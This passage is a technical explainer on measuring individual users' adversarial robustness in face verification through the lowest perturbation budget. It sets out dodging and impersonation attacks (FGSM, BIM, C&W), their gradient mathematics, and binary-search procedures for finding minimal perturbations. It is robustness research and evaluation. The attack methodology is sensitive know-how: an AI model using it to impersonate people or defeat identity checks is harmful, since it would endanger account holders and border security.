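# Lowest perturbation budget as a measure of individual users' adversarial robustness in face recognition

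## Face verification and small adversarial changes to images

Face verification is the automated comparison of two photos to decide whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, banks to open accounts remotely, and border agencies to check travellers against their documents. The neural networks behind it make few mistakes on ordinary photos, but changing a photo's pixels very slightly, in the right pattern, can reverse the decision while the picture looks the same to a human. The lowest perturbation budget (LPB) measures how small that change can be for a particular person.

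### From photo to decision

Suppose an airport gate takes a traveller's photo and compares it with a stored one, the reference photo. The software first runs a face detector, which locates the face and a few landmarks on it, typically the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. It then aligns the picture by rotating, scaling and shifting it until the landmarks sit at standard positions, and crops it to the face. In *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of attacks on face recognition, every crop measures 112 by 112 pixels. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) cites a rise in accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63% for the network FaceNet after its developers added alignment.

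A neural network next turns each crop into an embedding, a vector of numbers (512 of them in many current networks). No single number in it means anything much. Training arranges the vectors so that photos of one person land close together and photos of different people land far apart, and the verification step uses only the distance between them. Yang and colleagues define that distance as

D(x₁, x₂) = ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖²

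where x₁ and x₂ are the two photos and f is the network. If D is below the verification threshold, the system accepts the photos as the same person. Otherwise it rejects them.

Most networks scale their embeddings to length one, so D ranges from 0 (identical direction) to 4 (opposite directions), with 2 for vectors at right angles. Many papers instead report the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is related to D by D = 2 − 2 × cosine. A higher cosine means a closer match, so two photos match when their cosine is above the threshold, or equivalently when their distance is below it. For ArcFace, a widely used network, the benchmark has a distance threshold of 1.432, which is a cosine of 0.284. At that threshold, the gate opens if the traveller's two photos are 0.80 apart and stays shut for a stranger's photo at a distance of 1.90.

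These numbers are for one network. Thresholds across the 15 networks in the benchmark range from 1.083 to 1.683, so some networks would accept a pair of images at a distance of 1.3 and others would reject it.

### Error rates

Researchers test a verification system on genuine pairs, which show one person twice, and impostor pairs, which show two different people. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of impostor pairs that the system accepts. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of genuine pairs that it rejects, and the true acceptance rate (TAR) is the share of genuine pairs that it accepts, or 1 − FRR. Some authors, including Galdi in *Fair and trustworthy biometric systems*, prefer the terms false match rate and false non-match rate from the ISO standard for biometric testing. These are equivalent to FAR and FRR when each decision uses a single comparison of two photos.

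Lowering the distance threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine users, so a TAR means little without the corresponding FAR. Researchers usually choose a FAR, find the threshold that produces it on a set of impostor pairs, and report the TAR at that threshold.

How much this adds to plain accuracy is visible in Garofalo, Van hamme and colleagues, in *One of a Kind*, a 2022 poster from the Belgian university KU Leuven. They tested six networks on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of 13,233 photos of 5,749 people. FaceNet and a newer network, FaceTransformer, look nearly alike on accuracy, at 99.23% and 99.82%. At a FAR of 0.05%, FaceTransformer accepts 99.73% of genuine pairs and FaceNet only 85.80%. (LFW's standard test list has 3,000 impostor pairs, so 0.05% of them is one or two pairs. Anything much stricter needs a bigger test set.)

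Real deployments are often much stricter. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) treat one false match in a thousand as medium security and one in a million as high security. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that, at the one-in-a-million setting, an algorithm from Iris ID failed to match 1.08% of genuine pairs of border photos in tests by NIST, the US standards agency.

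Whatever the setting, everyone normally gets the same threshold. In one analysis, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) took the threshold that gave a false match rate of 0.00003 on mugshots and applied it to every comparison.

### Dodging and impersonation

The error rates above are for unaltered photos. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a neural network gets it wrong. In face verification, the alteration can have two purposes.

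Dodging, which Kilany and Mahfouz call obfuscation, means changing a photo so that it no longer matches the person it shows. The attacker starts from a genuine pair and increases the distance, in the airport example from 0.80 to above 1.432. Impersonation means changing a photo so that it matches a specific other person. The attacker starts from an impostor pair and reduces the distance, for example from 1.90 to below 1.432. In both cases the attacker perturbs one photo and leaves the reference photo unchanged.

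"Attacker" is the conventional word for a person dodging recognition, though that person may only want privacy. Garofalo and colleagues consider a user who alters a picture before posting it online so that a face recognition system cannot link it to their other photos.

An attacker's options depend heavily on their access to the network. With white-box access, they know its architecture and parameters and can calculate exactly how changing each pixel affects the distance. With black-box access, they lack this information, so they may craft the altered photo on a substitute network and hope that it also fools the target, which it often does, or send the target many photos and learn from the scores it returns. White-box attacks are less realistic against a commercial service but test the network itself more rigorously. The LPB work of Garofalo and colleagues uses only white-box attacks.

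As of late 2026, black-box attacks often succeed, but the measured success rate depends on the test. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, note that reported protection rates for published privacy tools exceed 90% against black-box networks. However, most of those evaluations feed the network a whole photo or a rough crop, without the alignment that real systems perform. When Parlayıcı and colleagues put the same altered photos through detection and alignment, the dodging success of a standard attack fell from 54.8% to 24.4%. A stronger attack, which concentrates its changes on the face, fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%. When they rewrote the two attacks to account for alignment, success with detection and alignment rose to 74.6% and 98.2%, respectively.

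Impersonation attacks have also improved. Using 100 queries per target, Kim and colleagues fooled Amazon's Rekognition service in 92.8% of attempts on the LFW dataset, at the strict confidence threshold that Amazon recommends for police use. Their method reconstructs a face from the returned scores, so we can learn little from it about how small a change to an existing photo would be enough.

### Measuring the size of a change

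Researchers mostly measure the size of a change to an image in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images.

For example, an attacker might change the pixel values of a four-pixel grey image from 120, 64, 200 and 35 to 126, 62, 200 and 38. The changes are +6, −2, 0 and +3, so their ℓ∞ norm is 6 and their ℓ2 norm is √(36 + 4 + 0 + 9) = √49 = 7. The table compares this change with two others to the same image.

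| Changes to the four values | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm | Normalised ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6, −2, 0, +3 | 6 | 7 | 3.5 |
| +4, −4, −4, +4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 0, 0, +8, 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

Which change is smallest depends on the norm. The second is smallest in ℓ∞, since it alters every pixel but none by more than 4, while the first is smallest in ℓ2. The second and third are equal in ℓ2, although the second spreads over the whole image and the third alters a single pixel. A limit on ℓ∞ therefore permits a faint change everywhere, while a limit on ℓ2 lets the attacker concentrate most of the change in a few sensitive places.

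The last column corrects for the way the ℓ2 norm grows with image size. A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels holds 37,632 values (three per pixel, for red, green and blue). Changing every value by one level, which nobody would see, gives an ℓ2 norm of about 194. Yang and colleagues compare networks with different input sizes, so they divide the ℓ2 norm by the square root of the number of values. For the same one-level change, this normalised ℓ2 distance is 1 at any image size. It is a kind of typical change per value, and it can never exceed the ℓ∞ norm of the same change.

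The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that an attack may make to an image, and papers report it on two pixel scales. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but much software divides by 255 and works on a scale from 0 to 1. *FDeID-Toolbox* (2026), a software package for disguising faces in photos, has a default ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale. Yang and colleagues write ε = 8 for their black-box attacks and ε = 8/255 elsewhere in the same paper, and the two are the same size. A budget means little without its norm and pixel scale. For example, an ℓ∞ budget of 8 is a faint change on the 0-to-255 scale, but on the 0-to-1 scale it is larger than the whole range from black to white.

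### Three attacks

Once the norm and budget ε are set, the attacker solves a constrained optimisation problem. Among all altered photos within ε of the original, the attacker looks for the one with the largest distance D from the reference photo for dodging, or the smallest for impersonation. Three white-box methods appear repeatedly in the results tables. All of them use the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which D changes with each pixel value. The descriptions below are for dodging; for impersonation, the direction is reversed.

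The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the image in a single step. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it moves every pixel value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, and under ℓ2 it takes a step of length ε along the gradient. The method takes little computation but is crude, because the gradient at the original photo is reliable only near that photo.

The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each and adjusting the photo if it exceeds the budget. Yang and colleagues used 20 steps of 1.5ε/20 each, so with ε = 8 every step changes a pixel value by 0.6. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a name common in newer papers, is nearly the same but usually starts from a random point. Yang and colleagues left it out because the two methods performed similarly.

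Carlini and Wagner's method (C&W) searches for a photo that minimises the squared ℓ2 size of the change plus a penalty, c × max(threshold − D, 0), which is zero once the distance D reaches the threshold. It has no preset budget. A separate search sets the constant c, which balances the two terms. C&W is slower than BIM but tends to find smaller changes. The benchmark applies it only under the ℓ2 norm.

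These methods work with tiny changes. Against ArcFace, BIM succeeded at dodging with a median ℓ∞ budget of 1.53 on the 0-to-255 scale, so for half of the tested pairs no pixel value had to change by more than about 1.5 levels. For impersonation the median was 1.20. The lower figure for impersonation is a little surprising, since Yang and colleagues describe it as generally harder than dodging. In their white-box BIM results under ℓ∞, impersonation took the smaller change for every network except FaceNet, or 14 of the 15.

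### From test sets to individual people

The median and the more common attack success rate both describe a whole test set. To measure the success rate, the tester fixes a budget and counts the share of pairs whose decision the attack changes. The traveller at the gate cannot learn from either measure how easily someone could alter their own photo to defeat the system. The LPB is the smallest budget with which a given attack succeeds for a particular person. Yang and colleagues had already searched for such a value for each pair of photos, under the name minimum adversarial perturbation, in order to report the median. Garofalo and colleagues applied it to individual users and named it the lowest perturbation budget in their 2022 poster.

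## Defining the lowest perturbation budget for a photo and for a user

Garofalo and colleagues define the LPB with two equations. The first is the attacker's optimisation problem for x_adv, the altered version of a photo x, given a network f and a budget ε:

maximise D(f(x_adv), f(x)) subject to ‖x_adv − x‖ₚ < ε

where p is the norm, either ℓ2 or ℓ∞ in their experiments. The attacker has to choose ε beforehand, so the second equation gives the smallest ε that works:

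LPB(x) = min ε subject to D(f(x_adv), f(x)) < θ

Here θ is the verification threshold. In practice, they find the minimum with a binary search over ε.

The inequality in the second equation is reversed. In the first equation, D must be a distance, because the attacker increases it to get away from the original photo. A distance below θ means the two photos still match. An unaltered photo is at distance 0 from itself, which is below any positive threshold, so the second equation, taken literally, gives every photo an LPB of zero. Reading D as a similarity would correct the second equation but make the first one wrong, since the attacker would then be making the photos more alike.

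This is almost certainly a slip in the notation, not the experiments. The poster's text describes the LPB as the change needed to cross the threshold, and the plotted user scores for one network lie between about 1 and 2. The slip is easy to make because dodging succeeds below the threshold in work that uses cosine similarity, such as that of Parlayıcı and colleagues.

### Corrected definitions

Let A(x, r, ε) be the altered photo that a particular attack produces from photo x within budget ε, using r as the reference photo. For a system that accepts a pair when D < θ, the definitions are:

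Dodging: LPB(x, r) = min ε such that D(A(x, r, ε), r) ≥ θ

Impersonation: LPB(x, r) = min ε such that D(A(x, r, ε), r) < θ

The photos x and r are a genuine pair for dodging and an impostor pair for impersonation. For both attacks, Yang and colleagues require only that the system's decision about the altered pair be wrong. A pair that the system already gets wrong therefore has an LPB of zero. At a FAR of 0.05%, this applies to the 14.20% of genuine pairs that FaceNet rejects without any attack.

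The attack A is part of the definition. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defined a classifier's robustness at an image as the size of the smallest of all possible changes that alter the image's label. The LPB is based only on the changes that one attack finds, so it can equal or exceed the true minimum perturbation but never fall below it. Two LPBs are comparable only if they were computed with the same attack, norm, network, threshold and kind of reference photo.

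### Which photo to use as the reference

The poster's equations use the clean version of the attacked photo as the reference. Yang and colleagues use a different photo of the same person, which makes theirs quite a different test.

In the airport example, the traveller's two photos are 0.80 apart under ArcFace, and the threshold is 1.432. Embeddings of length one lie on a sphere, so we can convert these distances to angles. The two photos are 53.1° apart, and the system rejects a pair at 73.5° or more. The attacker has to turn a photo's embedding by the full 73.5° if the reference is the clean version of that photo, but only by 20.4°, in the right direction, if the reference is the other photo.

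*AuraMask* (2026), which disguises privacy protection as photo filters, also tests an older tool, LowKey, with both kinds of reference. LowKey alters photos before people post them. In one test, ArcFace matched 97.4% of the altered photos to their own clean versions. In the other, it matched only 12.2% to another photo of the same person, compared with 90.5% when neither photo was altered. The two tests used different photo collections and cropping, so the choice of reference may not explain the whole gap, but FaceNet's match rate was also lower with another photo of the person (2.6%) than with the clean version (47.0%).

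A photo's own clean version is the right reference if the original is already in someone's database, which *AuraMask* treats as the worst case for the person hiding. Using it also lets a tester score people who have only one photo. Another photo of the same person is the natural reference for a border gate or a bank, where the stored picture and the new one were taken on different occasions.

A photo that no longer matches its own clean version will usually, but not always, fail to match the person's other photos too. If the attack turns the traveller's embedding by 73.5° in a direction unrelated to the second photo, the cosine with that photo becomes 0.284 × 0.6 = 0.17, a distance of 1.66, and the system rejects the pair. If the attack turns it towards the second photo, the two end up only 20.4° apart and match better than before. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2020), in *Vulnerability of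 Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks*, found that this second case seems to be rare for pictures of pedestrians. They attacked each image using only that image as a reference, then had the network search for other pictures of the same person. On one dataset, mean average precision, a score for how highly the correct pictures rank, fell from 67.72% to 0.18%.

### Why FGSM cannot start from the photo's own clean version

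The first choice also creates a technical problem. The gradient of the squared distance with respect to the altered photo x′ is

∇D(x′, r) = 2 J(x′)ᵀ (f(x′) − f(r))

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixel values. At the start of the attack x′ = x. If r = x as well, the bracket is zero, and so is the whole gradient. Under ℓ∞, FGSM multiplies ε by the sign of zero and returns the original photo, whatever the budget. Under ℓ2 it divides zero by zero. BIM starts from the same point, so it gets stuck in the same way. Cosine similarity doesn't help, because it is at its maximum there and its gradient is also zero.

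Researchers in neighbouring fields have met this problem. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), which describes a method for making a classifier's outputs less sensitive to small input changes, notes that a linear approximation is useless here for this reason. To remedy this, Bouniot and colleagues add random noise within the budget and start the attack from the noisy image.

It may seem odd that random noise can rescue an attack that depends on finding a precise direction. Kreyssig and Woodland (2020), in *Cosine-Distance Virtual Adversarial Training for Semi-Supervised Speaker-Discriminative Acoustic Embeddings*, give the explanation for embeddings of voices. Near the starting point, the distance grows with the square of the change δ:

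D ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. After a tiny random step v, the gradient is approximately Hv, and multiplying by H stretches v most along the directions in which the embedding is most sensitive. So the noise only has to get the attack off the flat spot, and the gradient then supplies a good direction. In their experiments, one such step produced a change that increased the cosine distance by up to 10,000 times as much as the random noise did.

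Garofalo and colleagues report FGSM results for all six of their networks but do not mention a random start. They may have used one. Alternatively, their experiments may have used a different reference photo from the one in their equations, since they ran their attacks on Yang and colleagues' software, which takes a separate reference photo.

### A first-order estimate

With another photo as the reference, the gradient at the start is generally not zero, and it gives a quick estimate of the LPB. Write D₀ for the starting distance between x and r, and g for the gradient of D at x. For a small change δ,

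D(x + δ, r) ≈ D₀ + g·δ

An attacker with budget ε wants to make g·δ as large as possible. Hölder's inequality limits it to

g·δ ≤ ‖δ‖ₚ ‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and some choice of δ always reaches the limit. The norm with subscript q is the dual norm. For an ℓ2 budget, the dual norm is also ℓ2. For an ℓ∞ budget it is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, and the best δ changes every pixel value by ε in the direction of its gradient, which is the FGSM step. The largest distance within reach is therefore about D₀ + ε‖g‖_q. Setting this equal to θ gives

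LPB ≈ (θ − D₀) / ‖g‖_q

For impersonation, the numerator is D₀ − θ. The formula is exact when D is a linear function of the pixels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that the same duality yields both the best first-order attack and the distance to a linear decision boundary. DeepFool turns the estimate into an attack by taking the step, recalculating the gradient and repeating until the label changes.

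The numerator is how far the pair's distance is below the threshold, and the denominator is the network's sensitivity to changes in that photo. The table gives made-up sensitivities for three photos at ArcFace's threshold, in distance per pixel level on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Photo | Starting distance | Room | Sensitivity | Estimated LPB (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.632 | 0.40 | 1.58 |
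| Second | 1.20 | 0.232 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.632 | 1.09 | 0.58 |

The second and third photos are equally fragile, but for different reasons. The second photo's matching score is close to the threshold, perhaps because of an unusual pose or because the reference photo is ten years old. An operator can see this from ordinary matching scores and fix it with a better reference photo. The third photo matches its reference as well as the first does, so its score doesn't reveal the weakness. An operator would need a gradient calculation to find it and would probably have to retrain the network to remove it.

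Room and sensitivity aren't independent, because the gradient formula above contains the factor f(x) − f(r). As f(x) approaches f(r), the room grows and the gradient tends to shrink. When the two are equal, the gradient is zero and the first-order estimate is wrongly infinite, so the second-order approximation is needed. For an ℓ2 budget, it gives LPB ≈ √(2θ/λ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of H.

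For real face networks, the first-order estimate is better for explaining why a photo is fragile than for replacing the attack. If D were linear in the pixels, no ℓ∞ attack, including BIM, could improve on FGSM. But in Yang and colleagues' dodging results, the median ℓ∞ budget falls from 1.97 with FGSM to 1.53 with BIM for ArcFace, and from 2.64 to 1.59 for a ResNet50 network, so the distance curves noticeably even over changes this small.

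Ranking photos by their room alone would take less computation. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) tested the equivalent for image classifiers, comparing the margin in a network's output with the estimated smallest change to the input that would alter the decision. The rank correlation was as high as 0.86, though it was clearly weaker for two of the networks. Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks trained to resist attacks. Most face recognition networks have had no such training, so their sensitivity may vary more from photo to photo.

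### From several photos to one user

Garofalo and colleagues give each user the average LPB of their photos. If each altered photo is compared with a separate reference photo, the tester also has to choose which pairs to average. Four photos of one person form 12 ordered pairs, since each photo can be altered and compared with any of the other three. The tester can average over all 12 pairs, or can fix one photo as the reference, as a real system would, and average over the other three photos.

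The mean is not the only reasonable summary. Suppose two users have four photos each, with these LPBs:

User A: 0.4, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2

User B: 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5

| Summary | User A | User B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.60 | 1.35 | A |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 1.20 | B |
| Lower quartile, nearest rank | 0.40 | 1.20 | B |
| Lower quartile, interpolated | 1.45 | 1.28 | A |
| Share of photos below a budget of 1.0 | 25% | 0% | B |
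| Share of photos below a budget of 1.6 | 25% | 100% | A |

User A has one very weak photo and three strong ones. An attacker who can choose which photo to alter will choose the weak one, so the minimum is the right summary for that threat, and B is safer. If the attacker has to work with whatever picture a camera took, the share of photos with minimum perturbations below a fixed budget is more informative. This share is the attack success rate for one person, and the choice of budget can reverse which user ranks as safer, as the last two rows show. Yang and colleagues produce their success-rate curves for whole networks in the same way, by counting how many minimum perturbations fall below each budget.

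A low quantile is meant to be less erratic than the minimum while still reflecting weak photos. With four photos, it helps little. One standard convention for the lower quartile returns the minimum, while another interpolates between the two lowest values and ranks A ahead.

The mean also cannot be computed if the attack fails on even one of the user's photos at every budget the tester tries, because that photo has no LPB. The tester can still report the share of photos with an LPB below any budget within the tested range.

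### Users with few photos

LFW averages 2.3 photos per person, and most people in it have only one. Garofalo and colleagues computed LPBs on a selected subset but do not give the number of photos per user.

With so few photos, a user's rank may depend largely on which photos are in the dataset. User A's mean is 0.25 higher than B's, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.41, almost all of it due to A's one weak photo, so we can't tell whose mean would be higher over many photos.

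A user's minimum LPB tends to fall as the number of photos rises. If the LPBs of a user's photos are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the chance that at least one of n photos falls in the lowest tenth of that distribution is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 34% for four photos and 99.5% for 50. A person with 50 photos will therefore tend to look less robust than an equally robust person with four. To compare minimums fairly, a tester should use the same number of photos from each person.

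To test whether the ranking is repeatable, a tester can split each user's photos at random into two halves, compute a user-level LPB from each half, and measure how well the two rankings agree. The halves should have separate reference photos, because sharing one poor reference photo would lower both scores and make the ranking look more stable than it is. The tester should repeat this over many random splits. Rerunning the attack on the same photos with new random starts would show how much of the disagreement comes from the attack.

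The number of photos needed depends on how much users differ from each other compared with how much one user's photos differ. If B is the variance between users and W is the variance among one user's photos, the reliability of a mean over n photos is

B / (B + W/n)

For example, if the standard deviation is 0.3 between users and 0.6 within a user, the reliability is 0.2 with one photo, 0.5 with four and 0.8 with 16. Garofalo and colleagues report neither these variances nor a split-half test, so we don't know how repeatable their users' ranks are.

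### Is a high score good for the user?

Whether a high dodging LPB is good for a user depends on what the user wants. At an airport gate it protects the traveller, because an attacker who wants the gate to reject them has to change their photo more. But when the same traveller alters a holiday picture for privacy before posting it, a high LPB means that they have to alter the picture more. Garofalo and colleagues draw this second conclusion themselves, writing that the result indicates whether a face is harder to protect with anti-facial-recognition tools.

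The LPB is also stronger evidence for privacy than for security. It is the size of a change that worked, so a user who wants to hide from that network knows that a change of this size can be enough. An account owner needs to know that no smaller change would work, which the LPB can't establish. Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018) treat the two purposes differently in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*. To measure the security of a Twitter-bot detector, they computed the provably smallest change that evades it, but to judge attacks as a privacy defence against traffic analysis, they accepted upper bounds on the change needed.

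On either reading, white-box LPBs of 1 or 2 are far too low to guide how much a user should alter a picture. Someone posting a photo rarely knows which network will process it, and hiding from an unknown network takes a much larger change. Parlayıcı and colleagues crafted alterations on three networks and tested them on a fourth, using each photo's clean version as the reference. When they fed the network whole photos, a momentum version of BIM succeeded 3.2% of the time with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, 59.6% with 16 and 96.3% with 32.

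Even the higher scores are low in absolute terms, which matters for security. Ngnawé and colleagues warn that distances to the decision boundary may mean little for networks with no resistance to attack, because every input is close to the boundary. An ℓ∞ LPB of 2 is twice an LPB of 1, but people would struggle to see either perturbation.

### Who an impersonation score belongs to

A high dodging LPB doesn't protect an account from takeover, which requires impersonation. In *A Multi-task Adversarial Attack Against Face Authentication* (2024), an attacker impersonates a target by altering their own photo to match the target's stored photo. The impersonation LPB is therefore defined for a pair of people and depends on both.

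To get a score for one person, the tester has to combine many pairs. Suppose two attackers need these budgets against two targets:

| | First target | Second target |
|---|---|---|
| First attacker | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Second attacker | 1.9 | 1.7 |

The average of a row measures how easily an attacker can pass for other people (1.5 for the first attacker and 1.8 for the second). The average of a column measures how exposed a target is (1.4 for the first target and 1.9 for the second). The first attacker is the better impersonator on average but does worse than the second attacker against the second target. For a target worried about a determined attacker, the relevant number is therefore the lowest in their column, which is 0.9 for the first target and 1.7 for the second. Like the minimum over photos, this number tends to fall as the tester adds attackers, so it can only be interpreted alongside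 the number of attackers tested.

In impersonation, only the attacker's photo changes, so the first-order estimate uses the gradient at that photo. The target affects the score only through the position of their reference embedding. A target might have a low dodging LPB because their photos are highly sensitive to small changes, but that doesn't necessarily make them easy to impersonate.

In what *A Multi-task Adversarial Attack Against Face Authentication* calls the grey-box setting, the attacker has never seen the stored photo and may have to guide the attack with another photo of the target. The system still compares the result with the stored photo, so the definition then needs two reference photos, one to guide the attack and one to decide whether it succeeded.

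## Estimating the budget by binary search

No formula gives a photo's LPB exactly, so a tester has to run the attack at different budgets. Binary search keeps the number of runs small. The tester finds a budget at which the attack fails and a larger one at which it succeeds, then tries the midpoint. If the attack succeeds there, the midpoint becomes the new upper limit; if it fails, the midpoint becomes the new lower limit, and the tester repeats the process. Garofalo and colleagues report using a binary search but give no settings for it. They used Yang and colleagues' software, so the procedure below follows the one that group published.

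### The algorithm

The inputs are a photo x, a reference photo r, a network with its threshold θ, an attack with its norm, an increment s, and a cap ε_max at which the tester stops. A run succeeds if the system misclassifies the altered pair.

1. Compare x and r without any change. If the decision is already wrong, return 0 and stop.
2. Set low = 0 and ε = s.
3. Run the attack with budget ε. If it succeeds, set high = ε and go to step 4. If it fails, set low = ε, add s to ε and repeat this step. If ε would exceed ε_max, return "above" the largest budget tried and stop.
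4. Run the attack with the budget halfway between low and high. If it succeeds, lower high to that budget. If it fails, raise low to it.
5. Repeat step 4 until it has run ten times, then return high.

The output is `high` because the tester has an altered photo that works at that budget, but only a failed attempt at `low`.

Yang and colleagues use ten halvings but don't give the increment or the cap. BIM's 20 steps of 1.5ε/20 scale with the budget, so every run can reach its full budget in 14 steps and use the other six to improve the photo. With a fixed step size, the search could not distinguish between larger budgets. For example, 20 steps of 0.1 could change a pixel value by at most 2, so every run with a budget above 2 would be the same attack.

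### A worked example

Suppose that BIM first succeeds on the traveller's photo at an ℓ∞ budget of 1.37 on the 0-to-255 scale, and at every larger budget too. With an increment of 1, the attack fails at 1 and succeeds at 2. The first four halvings are:

| Halving | Budget tried | Result | Interval left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | Success | 1 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 | Failure | 1.25 to 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.375 | Success | 1.25 to 1.375 |
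| 4 | 1.3125 | Failure | 1.3125 to 1.375 |

Each halving cuts the interval in two, so after ten its width is 1/1024, or about 0.001. The search returns 1.3701.

A tester can check that a search has converged by confirming that the final matching scores lie just past the threshold. ShawnXYang's *Face Robustness Benchmark*, a public code page, lists four sample results for FGSM dodging attacks on the MobileFace network. The network's distance threshold of 1.578 corresponds to a cosine of 0.211, and the four altered photos have cosines just below it, between 0.2093 and 0.2109. Two of the four photos show the same person and were compared with the same reference photo, yet one needed an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.20 and the other only 2.10.

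### Computing cost

The example took 12 runs, two to bracket the answer and ten to narrow it down. At 20 gradients per run, one photo requires 240 gradient evaluations. For 1,000 users with three photos each, and one reference photo per search, the total is 720,000. The total doubles if the tester compares every photo with both of the user's other two.

FGSM needs much less computation than this. It uses only the gradient at the original photo, and that gradient doesn't depend on the budget, so the tester can calculate it once and reuse it. Testing each further budget takes just one forward pass, which calculates the altered photo's embedding, to see whether the photo still matches.

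Processing photos in batches on a graphics processor also saves time, but after the first halving each photo needs its own budget. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 attack implementations on image classifiers and found that only one of the six attack libraries tested let fixed-budget attacks use a different ε for each image in a batch.

For attacks that need a preset budget, Cinà and colleagues instead start at one pixel level under ℓ∞, double the budget after a failure or halve it after a success until they have seen both, and then bisect. Doubling helps when budgets vary widely. A photo with an LPB of 10.3, which is typical of the face networks that Yang and colleagues trained to resist attack, takes 11 runs to bracket in increments of 1 but only five by doubling. Doubling leaves a wider bracket, 8 to 16, which takes three more runs to narrow to a width of 1.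 Both searches then need 10 more runs, for a total of 18 with doubling and 21 with increments of 1.

They also divide the work differently. Their search uses ten runs and at most 2,000 queries in total. A query is one forward or one backward pass through the network, so each run has about 100 attack steps. On the traveller's photo, two runs would find the bracket and the other eight would narrow it to 1/256.

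For the same 240 gradients, a tester would probably do better with six halvings of 30 steps each than with ten halvings of 20. The attack would be stronger, and the resolution would be 1/64, still fine enough to separate most users. A resolution of 1/1024 is far finer than the difference between attacks. For ArcFace, the FGSM and BIM medians differed by 0.44.

### When a larger budget fails

Binary search relies on monotonicity, meaning that an attack that succeeds at one budget must also succeed at every larger one. The existence of a successful change is always monotonic, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. For example, a change of size 1.2 that crosses the threshold is also allowed at a budget of 1.5.

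However, a particular attack may not find it. As the budget grows, FGSM moves the altered photo along a fixed line, except where pixel values reach the end of their range, and the distance D can rise above the threshold and then fall back below it. BIM's steps grow with the budget, so a larger budget sends it along a different path, which may end at a less effective alteration.

Suppose an attack on another photo fails at a budget of 1, succeeds from 1.1 to 1.2, fails again, and then succeeds from 1.6 upwards. The search tries 1.5 first. The attack fails there, so the search discards everything below 1.5, including the working range from 1.1 to 1.2. The attack then succeeds at 1.75 and 1.625 and fails at 1.5625, and the search eventually returns 1.6006. The smallest budget that works is 1.1, so the result is about 45% too high.

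The result is still an upper bound on the lowest budget, because the attack succeeded at 1.6006. Bisection always ends at a boundary between a failure and a success, but it may miss a lower one. These errors can only raise scores, but they may raise some users' scores more than others and so change the ranking.

A coarse grid search before bisection can't skip over a range of successful budgets that is at least as wide as the grid spacing. With an increment of 0.1 instead of 1, the first stage would succeed at 1.1, and bisection would continue between 1.0 and 1.1. On the traveller's photo, this grid takes 14 runs to reach 1.4. Seven halvings then give a resolution of 1/1280, for a total of 21 runs instead of 12.

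An attack with a random starting point may fail once and succeed when restarted. If it has a 30% chance of success at some budget, five independent attempts have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once. Restarts matter most at the first few midpoints, since the search never returns to a half it has discarded, but they also use up queries. Cinà and colleagues ran a test with a fixed limit on queries, in which an attack would score 100% if it found the smallest change found by any attack for every image. An attack called APGD scored 90.9% in its original version, which starts once, and about 26% in a library version that starts five times, because the extra starts used up the queries before the search could reach smaller budgets.

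A successful photo often differs from the original by less than the budget allowed. With a budget of 2, each BIM step is 0.15, so if the photo crosses the threshold after nine steps, no pixel value has changed by more than 1.35. The tester can then lower high to 1.35 instead of 2. To detect when the photo crosses the threshold, the software has to check every intermediate photo, which adds almost no computation because BIM already computes the embedding at every step. Many implementations return only the last photo, so Cinà and colleagues wrapped the networks in code that saves the best one.

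The tester should keep the smallest successful change from any run, including grid runs and restarts, and report its size. That change can also be the starting point for a further search. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Roli and colleagues take an image that already fools the classifier and do a ten-step binary search between it and the original to get closer to the decision boundary. For a face photo, this would take ten forward passes and no gradients.

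The last two remedies give the size of the smallest successful perturbation found anywhere in the search, which can be slightly below the smallest budget at which a complete run succeeds. This size is the better number for most purposes because it is a tighter upper bound on the true minimum perturbation. A tester should state which of the two numbers they report.

If every run starts from a new random point, an unlucky failure at 1.5 can also push the traveller's score from 1.37 to above 1.5. It is better to use one seed for all the budgets in a search and then repeat the whole search with other seeds. The spread of the results shows how much the score depends on chance, and the lowest result is the best estimate. Using more seeds tends to lower that estimate, so every user should be tested with the same number of seeds. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), a comparison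 of attacks on image classifiers, lists seed 42 for the main run and seeds 43 to 47 for five restarts.

### Photos without an ordinary score

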